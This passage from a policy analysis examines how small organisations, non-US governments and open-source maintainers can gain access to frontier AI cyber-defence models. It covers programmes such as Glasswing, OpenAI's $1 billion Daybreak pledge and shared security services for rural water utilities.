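Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the US government to run its own differential access programme. A task force that includes the intelligence agencies would identify who most needs strong models, and officials would negotiate access for federal agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators. The agreements would cover cheaper models as well as the best ones. The government would also use AI to repair software it develops for its own use, which Glasswing does not cover. National laboratories, AI companies and infrastructure operators would build tools that suggest other protections when a hospital or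 utility can't install a patch.

The main objection is that this would give more power to an executive branch that has kept its current rules secret. The proposal also gives priority to the systems most critical to national security, so a village water system could be among the last to get access.

CSIS would involve Congress more. It wants lawmakers to require, or at least strongly encourage, checks for vulnerabilities across government and civilian networks, and to pay for work at small and medium-sized businesses, local utilities and open-source projects. It also proposes a new federally funded research centre to collect data on breaches and publish quarterly reports. CSIS supports the 30-day review, but wants it to be as transparent as possible and compulsory for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

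This plan would be slow to take effect. CSIS itself says organisations should strengthen their defences within months, but Congress would first have to pass a law and a budget. The new centre would then need experts, almost all of whom work in the private sector, according to CSIS. Open-weight models have been matching the best closed ones within four to seven months, so a centre that opened in 2028 would be too late for the current models, though it could still help with later ones.

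### Countries left outside

Organisations outside the US have the least influence over any of these methods. They can't vote for the officials who approve customers, and a company can refuse them because of their country's laws. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that by the start of June, the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos Preview, Anthropic had offered the EU access, and OpenAI had agreed to give the European Commission access to its own security model. Most other governments and central banks had no access, and risked becoming dependent on American firms for their security.

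Chatham House, a British foreign-policy think tank, sees two options for these countries. They can align with the US or China, offering data, energy or favourable treatment in return for access. Or they can work together by sharing information about threats, forming joint emergency teams and negotiating with AI companies as a group. Chatham House prefers cooperation because alignment doesn't guarantee access to the best models in a crisis.

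The export controls of 12 June supported that argument within two weeks. They applied to every foreign national, including citizens of America's closest allies, so alignment with Washington protected nobody from losing Fable 5 during the 18 days the controls lasted.

Cooperation also has a weakness, because a group of countries without a frontier model still has to ask for access to one. Chatham House acknowledges that the existing network of governments that shares information about AI risks was not designed for political action. Any government can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which strengthens its bargaining position a little, but using it means relying on a Chinese developer's model.

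Anthropic extended Glasswing to more than 15 countries in June, and OpenAI said in September that it would bring its support for small defenders to partner countries within weeks. It is still unclear whether the US framework allows foreign governments to be trusted partners, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with them.

### OpenAI's $1 billion pledge

Approval does little for an organisation that can't pay for the model or put it to work. On 3 September, OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships for defenders with few resources. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), the company aims for them to use the money within six months, or by about early March 2027. The US comes first. Water systems, electricity grids, state and local governments, smaller banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers can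 apply, but applying doesn't guarantee funding or access to a model.

A billion dollars buys a lot of AI in total, but little for each organisation. The US has about 50,000 community water systems, and more than 90% of them serve fewer than 10,000 people, according to Cybersecurity Dive. If OpenAI divided the whole sum equally among them, each would get about $20,000.

That $20,000 would pay for 8,000 of the $2.50 code checks with GPT-6-Cyber described earlier, far more than a small utility is likely to need. It would otherwise cover two months of a security specialist's time at $120,000 a year. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak* describes the billion as credit for OpenAI's own products, so a utility couldn't use it to hire anybody. Credits also cost OpenAI less than their face value if its prices are above its costs.

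The deadline also makes it hard to spread the money evenly. If the 2,000 organisations that already had approval shared the billion equally, each would have to use $500,000 worth of AI in six months. OpenAI therefore has to admit many small users quickly or let a few heavy users consume most of the money. Relying on heavy users is easier, but it would favour the eligible organisations that already have staff and software ready. Separate figures for the smallest users would show whether this is happening.

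OpenAI has begun to address the skills shortage through a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which provides threat warnings and emergency help to thousands of US public bodies, including schools, hospitals and utilities. The first participants get access to Daybreak, guided training, and hands-on help with checking findings and organising repairs. OpenAI has not said how many participants there are. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* notes that many of these organisations also need more workers who understand the physical systems they protect.

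A week after the pledge, OpenAI announced an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government. Federal, state, local and tribal bodies pay half price for usage and nothing for licences that normally cost $15 per user per month. The terms run from 1 October 2026 to the end of 2028. A town that licensed 40 employees would save $7,200 a year in licence fees (40 × $15 × 12).

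Negotiated cloud discounts go mainly to large customers, but here the town gets the same rate as a federal department without having to promise a minimum spend. However, if OpenAI approves the town for Daybreak Red, the town pays the full commercial price for it. A privately owned clinic or water company probably doesn't qualify as a government body and would have to seek credits from the $1 billion instead.

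There is little evidence of results so far. Before the pledge, OpenAI had offered up to $1 million in free credits and other help to states and utilities after attacks on US water systems. It says teams used the support to check code and settings and to confirm fixes without interrupting the water supply, but not how many utilities were involved or how many flaws were found. OpenAI reported that a meeting in September drew utilities from 40 states and the District of Columbia that together serve more than half of the US population. A few dozen large utilities could account for most of those people, so we can learn little about small ones from this figure. No public figures yet show how much of the pledged billion has been used by small organisations.

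### Shared services and coaching

Small organisations can also share security staff. In August, the National Rural Water Association and DEF CON Franklin, a volunteer project that grew out of a hacker conference, launched the Water Watch Center. It pays five security firms to watch the networks of utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people. The utilities pay nothing, and they don't need approval to use a frontier model because the firms do the work. Rural systems usually have no security experts of their own (Geller 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*).

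More than 100 water systems had contacted the center by late November, according to *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026). That is about 0.2% of the roughly 45,000 small enough to qualify. At that pace, reaching all of them would take about a century. New services often start slowly, and the center may speed up as utilities hear about it from their neighbours, but it would need far more money and staff to cover even a tenth of them.

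In *Project Kaleidoscope*, an essay for Tech Policy Press, Cleaveland (2026) proposes a national version of this approach. The plan would expand university security clinics and state volunteer corps, and fund regional centres that sell support below market price. These centres could get early access to models from AI companies and use them on behalf of many organisations. Cleaveland argues that free tools are not enough, and cites a study in which water utilities with a human coach were three times as likely to finish a security programme as those working alone. The study did not measure whether the coached utilities suffered fewer attacks.

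The hardest problem is the shortage of volunteers. By Cleaveland's figures, the groups she lists have deployed thousands, while millions of organisations need help. With 10,000 volunteers and two million organisations, each volunteer would look after 200. Strong models could help one person cover more organisations, which is a good reason to give the regional centres early access. But a centre that can reach hundreds of networks is also an attractive target, and third parties already play a part in about half of the breaches in Verizon's data. Security checks that seem excessive for one small clinic make more sense for such a centre.

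### Existing products and open-source maintainers

AI companies can also reach small organisations through products they already buy. OpenAI's partners announced more than 35 products and services that use Daybreak models on the day of the $1 billion pledge. OpenAI describes them as enterprise products, so a ten-person office may not use any of them, and the price of the underlying model can stop a security firm from selling its product cheaply. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models. Anthropic has since cut its prices by about two thirds, which would make Mythos about eight times as expensive if the smaller models still cost the same. For routine monitoring, a security firm may protect more small customers with a cheaper model.

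Direct access makes the most sense for a small group, open-source maintainers, since a single repair can protect everyone who uses their code. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Jim Zemlin (2026) promised that maintainers would get the tools free. Zemlin runs the Linux Foundation, which was a launch partner and channelled part of Anthropic's donations. He reported that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer who had been sceptical, now found some AI-written patches "pretty good".

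Better patches would save maintainers time, but somebody still has to review them. Anthropic donated $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. These organisations know the maintainers and are probably better placed than an AI company to judge who needs support. But the $4 million total comes to less than $4,000 for each of the 1,000-plus projects that Anthropic had scanned by June, which would pay for less than two weeks of a reviewer's time at the $120,000 a year assumed above.
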